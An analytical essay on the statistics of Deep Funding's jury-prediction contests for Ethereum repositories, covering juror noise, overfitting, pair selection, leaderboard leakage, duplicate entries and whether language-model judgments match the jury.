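There are several totals for the first jury's answers, and two of them are similar only by coincidence. kronosapiens analysed 402 votes on seed repositories, from 30 jurors who had compared 35 projects by the end of March 2025. In duemelin's thread, Gasquez describes 407 comparisons from 37 jurors, covering 47 repositories.

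| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 611 | Votes on seed repositories and dependencies, to March 2025 |
| 402 | Votes on seed repositories among those 611 |
| 407 | Comparisons used for training or the public ranking |
| 374 | Comparisons in duemelin's training file between two of the contest's 45 repositories |
| 628 | Comparisons in the trial's public file |
| About 650 | Niemerg's figure for the first phase of collection |
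| 700 | The organisers' round figure for the trial |

In the thread under *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers say they are holding back more answers until the current contest ends, which may explain the difference between 628 and 700. Niemerg's 650 could be 628 rounded up, but nobody has confirmed this.

The 407 comparisons were spread thinly. The median juror made 12, the least active made 2, and the most active made 23. Together, the jurors judged 321 different pairs, but 252 of these (78.5%) had only one juror. That leaves 69 pairs on which one juror's judgment can be checked against another's.

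The jurors were unanimous on 58% of those 69 pairs, not much more than the 44% expected if they had flipped coins. The 44% figure assumes that no pair had more than three jurors, which would mean 52 pairs had two and 17 had three. The 63% agreement that kronosapiens found on seed repositories comes from 60 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 51% and 74%.

Agreement about dependencies was 89%, which encouraged kronosapiens. This figure comes from only 28 pairs, but even the low end of its plausible range is 73%. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg says that the same dependency comparisons "largely failed", because the lists mixed critical libraries with formatting tools and maintainers found the task absurd. High agreement is consistent with this failure, because people agree easily when one of two options is obviously trivial, and such agreement is of little use in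 deciding how to divide money among the dependencies that matter.

### How far one juror or one answer moves the weights

Gasquez removed one juror at a time from the 407 comparisons and fitted the weights again:

| Juror removed | Comparisons | Average change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1Juror8 | 17 | 33.5% |
| L1Juror13 | 23 | 5.5% |
| L1Juror27 | 21 | 4.9% |
| L1Juror28 | 20 | 4.7% |
| L1Juror29 | 21 | 4.4% |

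The trouble was that L1Juror8 used much larger multipliers than the other jurors, and so had about eight times as much influence per answer as L1Juror13, who answered the most questions. The judging itself was spread fairly evenly, with the six busiest of the 37 jurors making 28% of the comparisons.

The innotech-ai team tried removing jurors who had answered few questions and, separately, jurors whose answers were inconsistent. Both changes worsened the team's results in cross-validation, which tests a model on answers left out of the fitting. The team concluded that the shortage of data mattered more than the quality of any one juror. This doesn't conflict with the finding that erratic jurors distort the fit, because a juror who does so can still know which repository is better.

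One juror's answer affects the allocation less than the story of Solidity and Remix suggests. In a least-squares fit of 374 comparisons among 45 repositories, each repository appears in about 17. Changing one multiplier from 5 to 999 raises Solidity's weight relative to most others by a factor of about 1.4. This increases its share of the fund from roughly 20% to the quarter that Niemerg reports. Solidity would get about 20% even with the smaller multiplier, so other jurors must also have rated it highly. Still, five percentage points of the fund is a lot of money to depend on one person's answer.

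The data also can't support much of the ranking below the top few places. In duemelin's fit, the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals has 16.8% and Prysm, a program for running an Ethereum node, has 2.1%. Checkpointz, a much smaller tool that helps new nodes catch up with the network, has 3.1%. With this many comparisons and this much disagreement, the fitted ratio between two repositories is typically off by a factor of about 2. The jury clearly rated the proposals above Prysm, but its comparisons give almost no reason to rank Checkpointz above Prysm.

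A preference for round numbers may partly explain why the jurors' median multiplier was 5. The language model Niemerg used to simulate jurors tended to output 5 regardless of the underlying weights.

### Fitting the jury and overfitting it

duemelin's best-fit error of 4.22 is surprisingly large, since a multiplier of 5 has a squared log of only 2.59. An equal split is one of the fits duemelin's method could have chosen, so the average squared log multiplier in the file must be at least 4.22. If the median multiplier was also 5 in this file, the large multipliers must account for the rest.

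The figure of 4.22 also flatters the fit, because duemelin chose the weights to match those same answers. There were 44 weights to choose freely, the last being fixed by the sum of 1. If jurors' errors are independent and equally large on average, the standard correction is:

noise variance = 4.22 × 374 / (374 − 44) = 4.78

This is the expected score for a model that matches the jury's average answer on every pair. The fitted weights would score worse, about 5.35, on new answers from the same jury, because they were fitted partly to noise.

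| Weights | Score on training answers | Expected score on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the training answers | 4.22 | 5.35 |
| Jury's true average on every pair | 4.78 | 4.78 |

On the training answers, the fitted weights beat a perfect model of the jury. This is how innotech-ai's overfitted entry could take first place.

An entrant could beat the plain fit on new answers by coming within a factor of about 2.1 of the jury's average ratios. Apparently few managed even that. Gasquez thought the plain fit would earn a top-three place. If that meant the final ranking, at most two of the 30 entries did better.

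Such a high placing seems to contradict his remark that the approach doesn't generalise. It probably generalises to new answers about the same repositories but not to new repositories. One reviewer made the same point about zoul404's prize-winning entry, a Bradley-Terry model that could not give a weight to a repository missing from its training data. This limitation hardly matters in a contest on a fixed list, but it does matter if the organisers want to use the winning model to choose projects for the next round.

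More elaborate models mostly failed for lack of data. Gasquez tried regression, random forests and support vector machines, three standard ways to predict a number from a list of features. He gave them GitHub statistics, the overlap between projects' main contributors, and numerical summaries of each repository's text. None predicted juror answers left out of training well. Another entrant, khawaish1902, found that direct optimisation worked better than using sophisticated features when training data was limited.

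kwachunling's graph neural network, which fell from the provisional top ten to no points, had even more room to overfit. It estimated each repository's value from its own features and those of the repositories jurors had compared it with. The posted code has more than 1,100 adjustable numbers, about three for every comparison, and trains on all the comparisons without setting any aside to detect overfitting. A submission can get no points for other reasons, but this design would probably have done badly on new answers under any prize rule.

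The most successful alternative, Gasquez's, didn't use the training data. Its weights came from comparisons made by language models, and it held first place on the public ranking most of the time. Adding the jurors' answers didn't improve its score. A few hundred noisy answers may have added little to what the language models had already learned about famous projects.

### The uneven split of the answers

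The totals fit the organisers' promise of equal thirds for each juror's answers, since 407 of 628 is 65%, close to the 67% expected under that rule. The imbalance that innotech-ai noticed was in individual jurors' answers.

A departure from the promised split would hardly matter for most jurors, but it could matter a good deal for L1Juror8. This juror has 17 answers in the training and public data, so the promised split would put 8 or 9 in the final set. An even split would put 17 there, and the 8-to-2 ratio that innotech-ai found for another juror would put about 4. Depending on the split, the juror's share of the final comparisons would range from 2% to 8%, and the juror's unusually large multipliers would further increase the effect on scores.

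innotech-ai also found that repositories which won more of their comparisons appeared in more of them, although the code was supposed to choose pairs at random. The team suspected that the missing losses were in the hidden answers, and reduced the weights of repositories that had won often but had few comparisons. Their results got worse. A more ordinary explanation is that organisers added repositories during the contest. The latecomers would have had fewer comparisons, and may have been less important to Ethereum than the original list.

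Changes like these also make it hard to compare scores from different months. Omniacs.DAO, the sixth-place team, complained in duemelin's thread that the datasets, jurors, scoring functions and deadlines had all changed during the contest.

### How many comparisons separate two models

Both entrants face the same jurors, so much of the noise in their scores cancels. If y is the log of a juror's multiplier and x₁ and x₂ are the two entrants' log ratios, the difference in their squared errors on that comparison is:

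(x₁ − y)² − (x₂ − y)² = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 2y)

The juror's error enters only through y, which the formula multiplies by twice the difference between the entrants. Averaged over n independent comparisons, the standard error of the difference in score is therefore:

2σδ / √n

Here σ is the typical size of a juror's error and δ is the typical difference between the entrants' log ratios. The noise variance of 4.78 gives a σ of 2.19. Researchers commonly want a result that chance alone would produce at most 5% of the time, and an 80% probability of getting it when a real difference exists. To meet both requirements, the true gap in score must be at least 2.8 standard errors.

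The easiest case is a contest between a model that matches the jury's average exactly and one that misses it:

| The worse model's typical miss | True gap in score | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 1.21 | 120 |
| A factor of 2.4 | 0.77 | 200 |
| A factor of 2 | 0.48 | 310 |
| A factor of 1.5 | 0.16 | 910 |
| A factor of 1.35 | 0.09 | 1,670 |
| A factor of 1.2 | 0.03 | 4,500 |

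An equal split probably belongs in the second row. If the log ratios follow a bell curve, Niemerg's median fitted ratio of 1.8 implies that an equal split would typically miss by a factor of about 2.4. The trial's 221 comparisons would be just about enough to detect a miss of that size. Fewer would be enough if the true weights are as spread out as duemelin's, which vary more than Niemerg's figure suggests.

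Real contestants are all wrong to some degree, and in different ways, which makes them much harder to rank. If two entrants both miss the jury's average by a factor of about 2, with unrelated errors and a true gap in score of 0.1, separating them reliably would take about 16,000 comparisons. With 221, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.30, and the better entrant finishes ahead only 63% of the time.

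With 30 entries, luck has even more chances to pick the winner. If all 30 missed by a factor of 2 and had unrelated errors, the winner would beat the average entrant by about 0.42 without being any more accurate. (Entries that shared a starting file or a method would differ less, and so would their scores.)

Choosing the wrong one of two such entrants would worsen the score only a little but could still redirect a lot of money, because their ratios for a typical pair differ by a factor of 2.8.

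### Why the number of jurors matters too

All these estimates assume independent answers, but a juror's answers have a good deal in common. An entrant with widely spread weights will tend to gain on one comparison after another from a juror who likes large multipliers. Statisticians allow for this by replacing n with an effective number of comparisons:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of answers per juror and r is the correlation between the score differences on two answers by the same juror. If the trial's 221 final answers came from the same 37 jurors, m is about 6. A correlation of 0.2 would then make the 221 answers worth only about 110 independent ones, and roughly double every figure in the table.

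Asking the same jurors more questions helps less and less. With 37 jurors and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of comparisons cannot exceed 185, even if each juror answers thousands of questions. Only new jurors can raise that limit, so GG24's difficulty in recruiting them is more serious than one would expect from its total number of evaluations.

### Which pairs to compare

For estimating weights, the choice of pairs can matter as much as their number. If each comparison is treated as a one-ohm resistor joining two repositories, the variance of the log ratio between any two repositories in a least-squares fit is σ² times the resistance between them, where σ² is the variance of a single comparison. Relative to one direct comparison, two direct comparisons halve the variance and a chain of three triples it. At the 2025 jury's noise level, the estimated ratio between the ends of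 such a chain would typically be off by a factor of 44.

Anyone can work out the total error before asking a single juror. The calculation uses the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each repository's number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the number between each two repositories everywhere else. The expected squared error of the log scores, added over all repositories, is:

σ² × Σ (1/λ)

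where the λ are the matrix's eigenvalues other than zero. A group of repositories with few links to the rest produces a very small eigenvalue, and so a large error.

Nihar Shah and co-authors (2016) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that better statistics can't remove this dependence on the network. They derived upper and lower limits on the best error any method can guarantee, and both depend on the Laplacian's eigenvalues. Their results let organisers choose a good set of pairs in advance. With 374 comparisons among 45 repositories, at the 2025 jury's noise, three ways of choosing them would give:

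| Pairs the jurors compare | Typical error in a ratio between two repositories |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all pairs | A factor of 2.1 |
| Every repository against one central repository | A factor of 2.9 |
| Each repository only against its neighbours in a chain | A factor of 19 |

GG24 had about 200 comparisons of its 98 seed repositories at the time of the organisers' update. If these were spread evenly and had the same noise, a typical ratio would be off by a factor of 4.6. Verdict's AI suggestions may have reduced the noise, but partly by drawing jurors towards the same answer.

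Gasquez has estimated that a round of about 100 projects would need more than 3,000 actively chosen comparisons for a relative error of 10%. That looks optimistic given the noise in 2025. At that noise level, 3,000 evenly spread comparisons would leave typical ratios off by a factor of about 1.5, and getting them within 10% would take about 51,000. Gasquez also mentions Rank Centrality, a method that needs a number of comparisons proportional to N log N for N projects. For 45 projects, N log N is about 170. The first jury made far more comparisons than that and the weights were still unstable, so the constant multiplying N log N matters a great deal here.

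Organisers who only want to choose between two models should ask jurors about pairs on which the models disagree, because a juror's answer can't separate models that give the same ratio. If two finalists usually differ by a factor of 1.35 but by a factor of 3 on some pairs, about 120 comparisons of the disputed pairs could separate the finalists as well as 1,670 random ones, assuming that one finalist is right about the disputed pairs. The organisers would have to close submissions before choosing the pairs, and then reweight the answers so that the disputed pairs don't count for more than their share.

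### Improving the evidence

The organisers want more judgments on the top repositories because, they say, more money goes to the top 10 than to the bottom 90. This was inconsistent with their own market prices at the time, which put the leader at 3.3% and so the top ten at no more than 33% of the fund. The top ten would get 57% under Zipf's law, and they got 72% in duemelin's fit for the 45 repositories. Concentrating jurors on the top repositories makes sense if the final weights are that uneven.

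The number of comparisons needed is proportional to σ², so halving jurors' typical error would cut it by three-quarters in every case. Verdict's project summaries could legitimately reduce this error by telling jurors what they are comparing. Longer deliberation seems less promising. kronosapiens found a median of 2.8 minutes per seed comparison and no link between the time jurors took and the size of their multipliers, and recommends asking for more and faster decisions. These times are only the gaps between votes. At that pace, 1,670 comparisons would take jurors about 78 hours, and 16,000 would take about 750.

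Jurors can also answer faster if they choose between two repositories without giving a multiplier. If their errors follow a bell curve and the two repositories are close in value, the choice alone carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a choice with a multiplier. It can carry more when some multipliers are far off. Shah and co-authors found that the error falls at the same rate for both kinds of answer, up to a constant factor.

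But choices alone can't distinguish a large difference in value from a small one that jurors see clearly, so someone has to assume how noisy the jurors are before turning choices into shares of a fund. The organisers kept the multiplier in GG24 because they feared a "peanut butter" allocation, spread almost evenly over everything. Such an allocation would also reward a project for splitting its code into three repositories to collect three shares. The organisers are still open to a pilot without the multiplier. A compromise would be to let jurors choose from a few grades, such as "about equal" or "far more valuable". *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues) develops a family of models that can use finer answers than a win or a loss.

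A robust loss limits the influence of extreme multipliers after jurors have given them. If 5% of answers had errors as large as the one from the 999 in the Solidity comparison, they would make up about a third of the noise variance, and limiting their influence would cut the required number of comparisons by about a third. That would be a useful reduction, from 16,000 to about 11,000, but still far more than 221.

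Entrants can also use comparisons of some projects to help estimate the weights of similar ones. In Anas's thread, Gasquez describes learning jurors' preferences from the public comparisons, then extending them to every GG24 repository using numerical summaries of what each one is. A comparison of two libraries can then affect the weights of other libraries like them, though he still expected a noisy result.

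If more evidence isn't available, the organisers could at least stop treating tiny leads as wins. Gasquez has suggested a paired bootstrap, which resamples the existing answers thousands of times and counts how often one model stays ahead of another. Resampling whole jurors instead of single answers would account for each juror's habits. Models that these tests can't separate would share a prize band. For the allocation itself, he proposes collecting comparisons until he'd expect another batch to move less than a set number of dollars.

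## Leaderboard feedback and duplicate entries

A public leaderboard gives entrants evidence about the jury beyond the published comparisons, because the score for each uploaded set of weights depends on juror answers the organisers mean to keep secret. An entrant who uploads often enough can learn those answers without knowing anything about the software, and one with several accounts can do it faster.

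### Why exact scores give away the answers

An entrant knows their own weights and the scoring formula, so the jury's answers are the only unknowns in the score. Each exact score therefore gives the entrant an equation in those answers. In principle, an entrant needs about as many independent scores as there are hidden values to recover the jury's answers. Noise in the answers doesn't prevent this, because the entrant is solving for the answers as recorded, including the careless ones.

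Entrants can move their weights towards the recorded answers without solving any equations, by keeping the changes that improve their score and undoing the rest. Choosing the best-scoring of several honest models also uses the leaderboard in this way. The harm depends on how much a model can memorise. For example, collinsaondongu used successive scores to tune a single temperature setting, which can't store the answers for 98 repositories.

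The leak is worse when the organisers score few repositories, because entrants have fewer values to discover and each value affects the score more. In GG24's dependency contest, the score is the sum of absolute errors within each repository, averaged over the scored repositories. Moving one percentage point of weight from one dependency to another can change the score by 0.0067 if the organisers score three repositories, but by only 0.00024 if they score all 83.

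Leaderboard feedback also makes a good score weaker evidence about the rest of the submission. Suppose an entrant's originality scores are off by 0.14 on average, and the ranking covers 16 of the 98 repositories. An entrant who learned and submitted those 16 values exactly would bring the public score to 0, but the average error over all 98 would only fall to about 0.12.

### What happened in GG24

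During GG24, the organisers published part of the jury data for each contest. Posts in Anas's thread and *Field Notebook*, a write-up of the originality contest with replies from other entrants, give these totals:

| Contest | What entrants submit | Jury data published during the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Seed repositories | 98 weights | Weights for 50 repositories, then comparisons covering 59 |
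| Originality | 98 scores | Scores for 16 repositories |
| Dependencies | 3,677 weights in 83 repositories | 162 weights in 3 repositories |

The three repositories with public dependency data were Checkpointz, Prysm and the developer tool Hardhat. About a week before the contest ended, the organisers released the jury's weights for them, and Ash checked a model against the file. The model's absolute errors totalled 1.2043, an average of 0.4014 per repository, which almost exactly matched its public score of 0.4007. Anas found that changing the weights in other repositories left the score unchanged. He also reports a lowest possible score of about 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰, which he attributes to rounding in the published weights. An entrant could get this effectively perfect score by copying 162 published numbers.

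Another entrant in the same thread trained a decision-tree model on those 162 weights and scored 0.0175. To test it on an unfamiliar repository, the entrant trained it on two of the three repositories and predicted the third. The average error was 0.0151 per dependency, which the entrant considers consistent with the public score. But the ranking adds up the errors over all of a repository's dependencies, and on that scale the test result is about 0.63. A model that Ash built mainly from source-code analysis scored much worse publicly, at 0.36, but about 0.38 in the same kind of test. The public ranking may well have put these two models in the wrong order for the other 80 repositories, although a test on three repositories is too small to confirm this.

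Ash's best public score from an actual model was 0.0753, which came from asking a language model to allocate the weights directly. Ash wrote the prompts for the three scored repositories after studying the correct answers. Two versions of this submission had different weights for the other 80 repositories and got the same score.

The Omniacs.DAO team used the ranking more openly. They gave the problem to ChatGPT and Grok, which proposed treating the leaderboard as a "sparse feedback signal" and searching outward from a strong public baseline. The team's account covers all three contests, with very different results:

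- **Dependencies.** The search reached 0.3428. By Anas's figures, the AI-generated weights that maintainers see would score about 0.346 unchanged, so if the team started from those, the search gained almost nothing.
- **Originality.** After trying random and uniform submissions, the team took the top score by giving every repository 0.76. They later improved on this with regression and by averaging their best files.
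- **Seed repositories.** The score fell from 0.3626 to 0.3263, and the team was in first place when they wrote.

Most of the improvement for seed repositories came from a file that had accidentally lost the weights at the end of its list. The scorer treated the missing weights as zeros, and the score improved. The team then deliberately gave zero to everything after about the 69th repository, and concluded that the jury penalises weight on "low-impact projects". Missing data could also explain the improvement, since Ash counted 39 repositories that appear in none of the released comparisons, and the public ranking may have had no weight for them. If the roughly 29 repositories given zero receive even a tenth of the fund in the final jury data, the zeros alone will add at least 0.2 to the team's score. Under the squared log error used in 2025, a single zero could have made the score infinite.

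The last steps of this search were too small to matter to any project. The team's four best files all scored between 0.3263 and 0.3265. A difference of 0.0001 means that at most $17.50 of the $350,000 goes to a different repository.

Learning from the leaderboard can still be useful. The first author in *Field Notebook* used a single exact score to work out that the jury's average originality rating was about 0.77. Raising the organisers' baseline to that average, without changing the order of the repositories, cut the error from 0.2925 to 0.1382. The correction probably applies to the unscored repositories too, because it reflects how the jury rates in general. The author distinguishes it from probing the leaderboard one repository at a time.

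Casuwyt, another entrant in the originality contest, got down to 0.0107 with a model that used the 16 published scores for calibration and validation. The contest had only about 50 originality judgments at the time of the organisers' update. An entrant is very unlikely to predict the average of a few people's opinions to within about one percentage point on repositories whose answers are hidden. Casuwyt points out that 84% of the repositories are outside the published set.

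### The Omniacs' 2025 entry and its reviewers

The Omniacs had tried the same approach in the 2025 contest. They explain in duemelin's thread that, after the contest's many changes, they gave up ordinary modelling and decided to overfit to the public leaderboard, which they considered the only fairly stable source of truth. They called this "grey hatting for good". They wanted a prize, but also hoped to learn which repositories mattered to the jury.

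One reviewer mentioned that the team also tried gaming the submission process and creating dummy accounts, which the reviewer found interesting but "not directly helpful for the competition scores". The reviews were otherwise warm. Another reviewer thought the write-up offered practical lessons for future contests. The fifth reviewer loved reading it but was reluctant to recommend it for a top place because the team admitted to the "sin" of overfitting on the leaderboard. The committee gave the write-up one of the five $2,000 prizes.

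Paying people to disclose a weakness is sensible, and software companies do it routinely, but it only helps if the organisers fix the problem. GG24's public rankings still showed scores to at least four decimal places, and the same team led one of the rankings using the same idea.

### Whether the final ranking used new answers

The organisers used separate juror answers for the final ranking in 2025, as they confirm in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. They had split each juror's answers between the public data and the final set, so the final answers were new to the entrants but came from the same round of judging.

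The change of data affected entrants differently. kwachunling lost a provisional top-ten place and got no points, whereas the Omniacs came sixth after overfitting on purpose. Much of what the Omniacs learned about the public answers would have applied to the final ones, because both sets came from the same pool of jurors and concerned the same 45 repositories.

GG24 entrants expected a similar step. The Omniacs said they would enjoy the bragging rights until the held-out data arrived, and Ash warned that every score in the dependency write-up was public. Their posts came before the final evaluation, so they can't show how much the rankings changed.

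### Duplicate entries

If the organisers blend three submissions equally and divide a $30,000 prize pool by share of the blend, each entrant receives $10,000. If one of them also enters a copy of his submission under another name, he has two of four entries. His share rises from a third to a half, so he receives $15,000 and the other two receive $7,500 each. With ten identical entries, he would have ten of twelve, or 83%.

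Copies also change the allocation. If one of three entries gives a repository 10% of the fund and the other two give it 2% each, the repository gets 4.7% under a plain average. Adding one copy of the first entry raises this to 6%, which is about $4,700 more from a $350,000 fund.

When only the best entry wins, submitting an exact copy doesn't help, but submitting a slightly different version gives the entrant another chance to win by luck. If 30 entries are equally good and their errors are unrelated, each has a 3.3% chance of winning. An entrant who adds nine more such entries has ten of 39, and a 26% chance. Yeung and colleagues argue for leaving the contest format partly because builders can submit several models and collect a prize for whichever proves accurate. In their alternative, influence depends on the money staked, so splitting $100 between two accounts gains nothing.

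Participants can have legitimate reasons to submit multiple entries. Ash kept three final submissions for the seed repositories and disclosed this in the write-up. All three treat the 59 repositories with public comparisons the same way but make different assumptions about the other 39. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it also gives Ash three chances to win if the organisers count only the best entry. A participant in a contest on another platform, DrivenData, objected to that rule in *Will there be a hidden private test set or the final ranking* because submitting more entries would raise the chance of winning. The participant asked the organisers to make people choose a fixed number of final entries before seeing the hidden results. Deep Funding could easily do the same.

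### Limiting the number and precision of scores

Submission limits reduce the number of scores an entrant can collect, but a daily limit may still allow too many. The DrivenData contest allowed three submissions a day, which over two months would give an entrant about 180 scores. That is more than the 159 weights that were free to vary across the three public repositories in GG24's dependency contest. A limit of about ten submissions for the whole contest would work better, but it would also hurt honest entrants who need to catch formatting errors, unless they could check their files without receiving a score.

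Rounding makes each score less informative. The Omniacs' dependency search stalled when their changes became too small to affect the score clearly, but they made progress again by taking larger steps. Rounding therefore slows a search without stopping it. Weekly scores would slow it further by giving entrants fewer chances to react.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a more careful rule, the Ladder, in 2015. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays, and the entrant learns only that the change didn't help enough. This stops entrants from building up a score through many tiny improvements, most of which are noise.

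Blum and Hardt proved that the best published score stays close to the submission's true score even when the entrant keeps adapting. For k submissions and n held-out answers, and errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed margin is proportional to:

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 50 submissions and 221 answers, the Ladder's error bound is 0.35 if the constant of proportionality is 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 13,000 answers. The Ladder may do better in practice than its guarantee, but it can't make three repositories representative of 83. The proof assumes that answers are independent, but answers from the same juror tend to be similar. Dummy accounts would also weaken the guarantee if the organisers kept a separate ladder for each account.

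### Identity checks and rules against copies

DrivenData's *Code submission format* allows each participant one account. Enforcing such a rule would be a bigger change for Deep Funding, where many entrants use pseudonyms. If the organisers checked identities only before paying prizes, they would stop one person from collecting several prizes, but not from using dummy accounts to gather scores, because that person would never need to claim a prize with those accounts. GG24's rule that entrants without a write-up get no prize doesn't prevent this either.

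Blending rules can remove the reward for exact copies without identifying anyone. The organisers could count identical files as one entry, or fit the shares to the jury's answers, in which case a copy adds no new information. Near-copies are harder to handle because a rule that groups similar files would need a threshold, and entrants who honestly started from the same baseline might fall within it. If the threshold is narrow enough to exclude them, a copier can add enough noise to fall outside it too.

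Code4rena, which runs contests to find security flaws in software, faced this problem when it let anonymous users register freely. Electisec describes Code4rena's solution as an exponential decay in the points for an issue as more people report it. Suppose the total reward falls by 10% with each extra report and is split equally among the reports. Someone who alone found a flaw would lose by reporting it twice, since their reward would fall from 1 to 0.9. But if a rival has also found it, reporting it twice would raise their reward from 0.45 to 0.54. Deterring this would require a steeper decay, which would also penalize honest people who report the same flaw.

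### New answers at the end

The strongest defence against leakage is to judge the final entries once on new answers, as long as those answers cover more repositories than the public ranking has exposed. More jury data on Checkpointz, Prysm and Hardhat would still favour entrants who had memorised the answers for those three. Answers from maintainers of the other 80 repositories would test whether a model works on repositories whose answers its builder hasn't seen. New jurors would also help, because entrants may have learned the earlier jurors' habits.

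With such a test in place, the organisers could publish all the practice answers at the start and drop the live ranking. Ash spent about a month on more than 50 dependency submissions whose scores stayed near 0.27, and could see which dependencies were wrong only after the release. Publishing the answers early would give everyone that information and remove the advantage of probing for it.

The GG24 committee that decides which juror comparisons count should also finish before anyone scores the final entries. Otherwise its members could see, or be suspected of seeing, which entrant each decision would help.

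## Whether predicting jurors amounts to measuring contribution

Testing a model on new jurors can show that it predicts the judgments of people who had no part in building it, but not that those judgments are right. If the model and a new jury both give a repository 13% of the fund, the model passes the test, even if the repository deserved 10%.

Yeung and colleagues argue that forecasts can do better than this if information about the jury's bias isn't public. They treat the jury's average weight for a repository as its true weight plus a bias. A forecaster who knows both will submit their sum, but if the bias is kept private, they reason, forecasters will submit the true weight. They suggest choosing the jurors late or hiding their names until the forecasts are in. They wrote this about traders in a market, but the argument applies equally to contest entrants, who also do best by submitting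 what they expect the jury to say.

### What hiding the jurors' names removes

Suppose a repository's true weight is 0.10, but half of the potential jurors would say 0.15 and the other half 0.11. A forecaster who knows which kind of juror will judge it submits 0.15 or 0.11. If the organisers hide the jurors' names, the best forecast is the average, 0.13. This forecast no longer depends on which kind of juror is chosen, but it still includes the extra 0.03 that jurors add on average, perhaps because the project is famous, which is worth $10,500 in a $350,000 fund.

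In general:

best forecast = expected true weight + expected bias

A forecaster who is unsure how biased jurors are may still expect some bias on average. If they think jurors are equally likely to add 0.03 for fame or to add nothing, they expect a bias of 0.015 and would submit 0.115 instead of 0.10.

The argument therefore holds only if forecasters expect zero bias for every repository. The true weights and the jury's weights both sum to 1, so whatever jurors add to some repositories they must take from others. A forecaster who can't tell which repositories jurors favour has no reason to adjust any of the weights. But forecasters can easily see a repository's fame, age, owner and type of software. If they believe jurors give too much weight to any of these, they will include that bias in their forecasts.

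Deep Funding's organisers publish jurors' earlier answers, so entrants don't need a theory of what jurors favour. An entrant who fits weights to those answers learns the sum of true weight and bias, but not how much of it is bias. The organisers also gave each juror in the 2025 file a code, such as L1Juror8, so entrants could study each juror's habits without knowing their name. Niemerg built a persona for each juror, and zoul404 weighted jurors by their reliability. In GG24, entrants could also learn from jurors' written reasons, in which Ash found "the real rubric", including market share, maturity and how hard a project would be to replace.

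Forecasters may also be biased. If they overrate famous projects as much as jurors do, they will submit 0.13 as their estimate of the true weight, even if they expect the jury to be unbiased.

### What forecasts can do about noise

The claim that forecasting removes noise is much stronger. A forecaster can't foresee which jurors will be careless or which pairs they will misjudge, so the best forecast leaves such accidents out. Suppose the jury's average is still 0.03 too high, and a single jury typically misses that average by 0.04:

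| Source of the weight | Typical error around the jury's average | Typical error around the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| One jury | 0.04 | 0.050 |
| A jury four times as large | 0.02 | 0.036 |
| A forecast of the jury's average, off by 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.036 |
| A perfect forecast of the jury's average | 0 | 0.030 |

Here a fairly good forecast reduces the error as much as quadrupling the jury, which would be useful when expert time is so scarce. But neither a larger jury nor a better forecast can bring the error below 0.03.

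The forecast must also contain information that the jury's noise hasn't affected. Entrants who only fit the published answers copy the errors in those answers, so their weights can be as noisy as the jury's.

### Language models that agree with the jury

Gasquez's entry in the 2025 contest is the best evidence that entrants can find such information. It led the public ranking most of the time without using any juror data. Its weights were fitted to 612 comparisons made by nine language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral. His tool, Arbitron, let each model search the web and look at GitHub before it picked one of two repositories. As he explains in the thread *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, he asked the models to compare repositories by "their contribution to the Ethereum ecosystem", rather than to guess what jurors would say.

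Language models asked about contribution therefore predicted the jury's judgments well. One explanation is that jurors and models both recognise contribution, in different ways and with different errors. Another is that both rely on reputation. The models learned about Ethereum largely from what its community has written, and the jurors come from that community. If a project's true weight is 0.10 and both add 0.03 for fame, they will agree on 0.13, just as they would if 0.13 were the true weight.

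Gasquez could test the second explanation by removing the names, giving the models figures on use and a description of what the code does, and checking whether their choices still matched the jury's. If they did, fame would be a less likely explanation. The test would be imperfect, because a model could recognise the most widely used Ethereum node program from almost any accurate description.

Ash's GG24 entry adds some evidence that language models and jurors rate some projects differently. Ash tested prompts for Claude on repositories whose jury weights were already public, and reports in the thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that the first prompt gave estimates that were far off for Solidity and Prysm. A better prompt was still wrong about Vyper, a language for writing Ethereum applications, and Aderyn, a tool that checks such applications for flaws. Jurors had rated both much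 higher than Ash expected. Ash concluded that language models often got a project's story right but its magnitude wrong, and that they overvalued some node programs because the category sounds important.

These misses count against the idea that the two groups simply share the same prejudices. But the released GG24 data had only 171 comparisons of 59 repositories, so a typical repository appeared in about six. Jurors may have known something about Aderyn that the model didn't, or a few enthusiastic answers may have inflated its weight.

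### Simulated jurors

Niemerg tried a more direct approach, asking language models to answer as particular jurors would. The reviewers of his 2025 entry disagreed about whether this was within the spirit of the contest. He tried again with the ten most prolific GG24 jurors while building the jurors' new application, and *Lessons from Building Verdict* calls the results "lackluster". The simulated jurors tended to choose whichever repository came first alphabetically.

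Niemerg could detect this fault without knowing any true weights, since the order in which two projects are named shouldn't affect their value. A preference for famous projects is harder to detect because a simulated juror that always favours the better-known project gives the same answer in either order. That preference may also make it agree with real jurors more often.

Even a successful simulation would only predict jurors better, including their biases. *Silicon Reviewers* proposes simulating the expert panels that award scientific grants. It would train AI agents on past evaluations, check them against real decisions, and then use them to compare funding rules cheaply. It cites 85% accuracy in earlier work on modelling individual people, but warns that simulated outcomes "cannot substitute for actual scientific productivity". The project also has a partner who can supply records of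 what happened after the panels' decisions, while Deep Funding has no comparable records.

### Models built on GitHub data

The 2025 models that used stars, commits and similar data predicted jurors poorly, largely because they lacked answers to learn from, so their results don't show whether GitHub data measures contribution. A metric that tracks contribution well could still fail to predict a biased jury, and one that measures only popularity could succeed.

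A more informative result comes from GG24, where Anas compared the jury's weights with PageRank, a measure that scores a repository highly if many important repositories depend on it. The rank correlation was −0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1. Anas calls the two anti-correlated, but the organisers had released jury data for at most 59 repositories. With so few, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about a third of the time. A safer conclusion is that PageRank did not predict the jury's weights.

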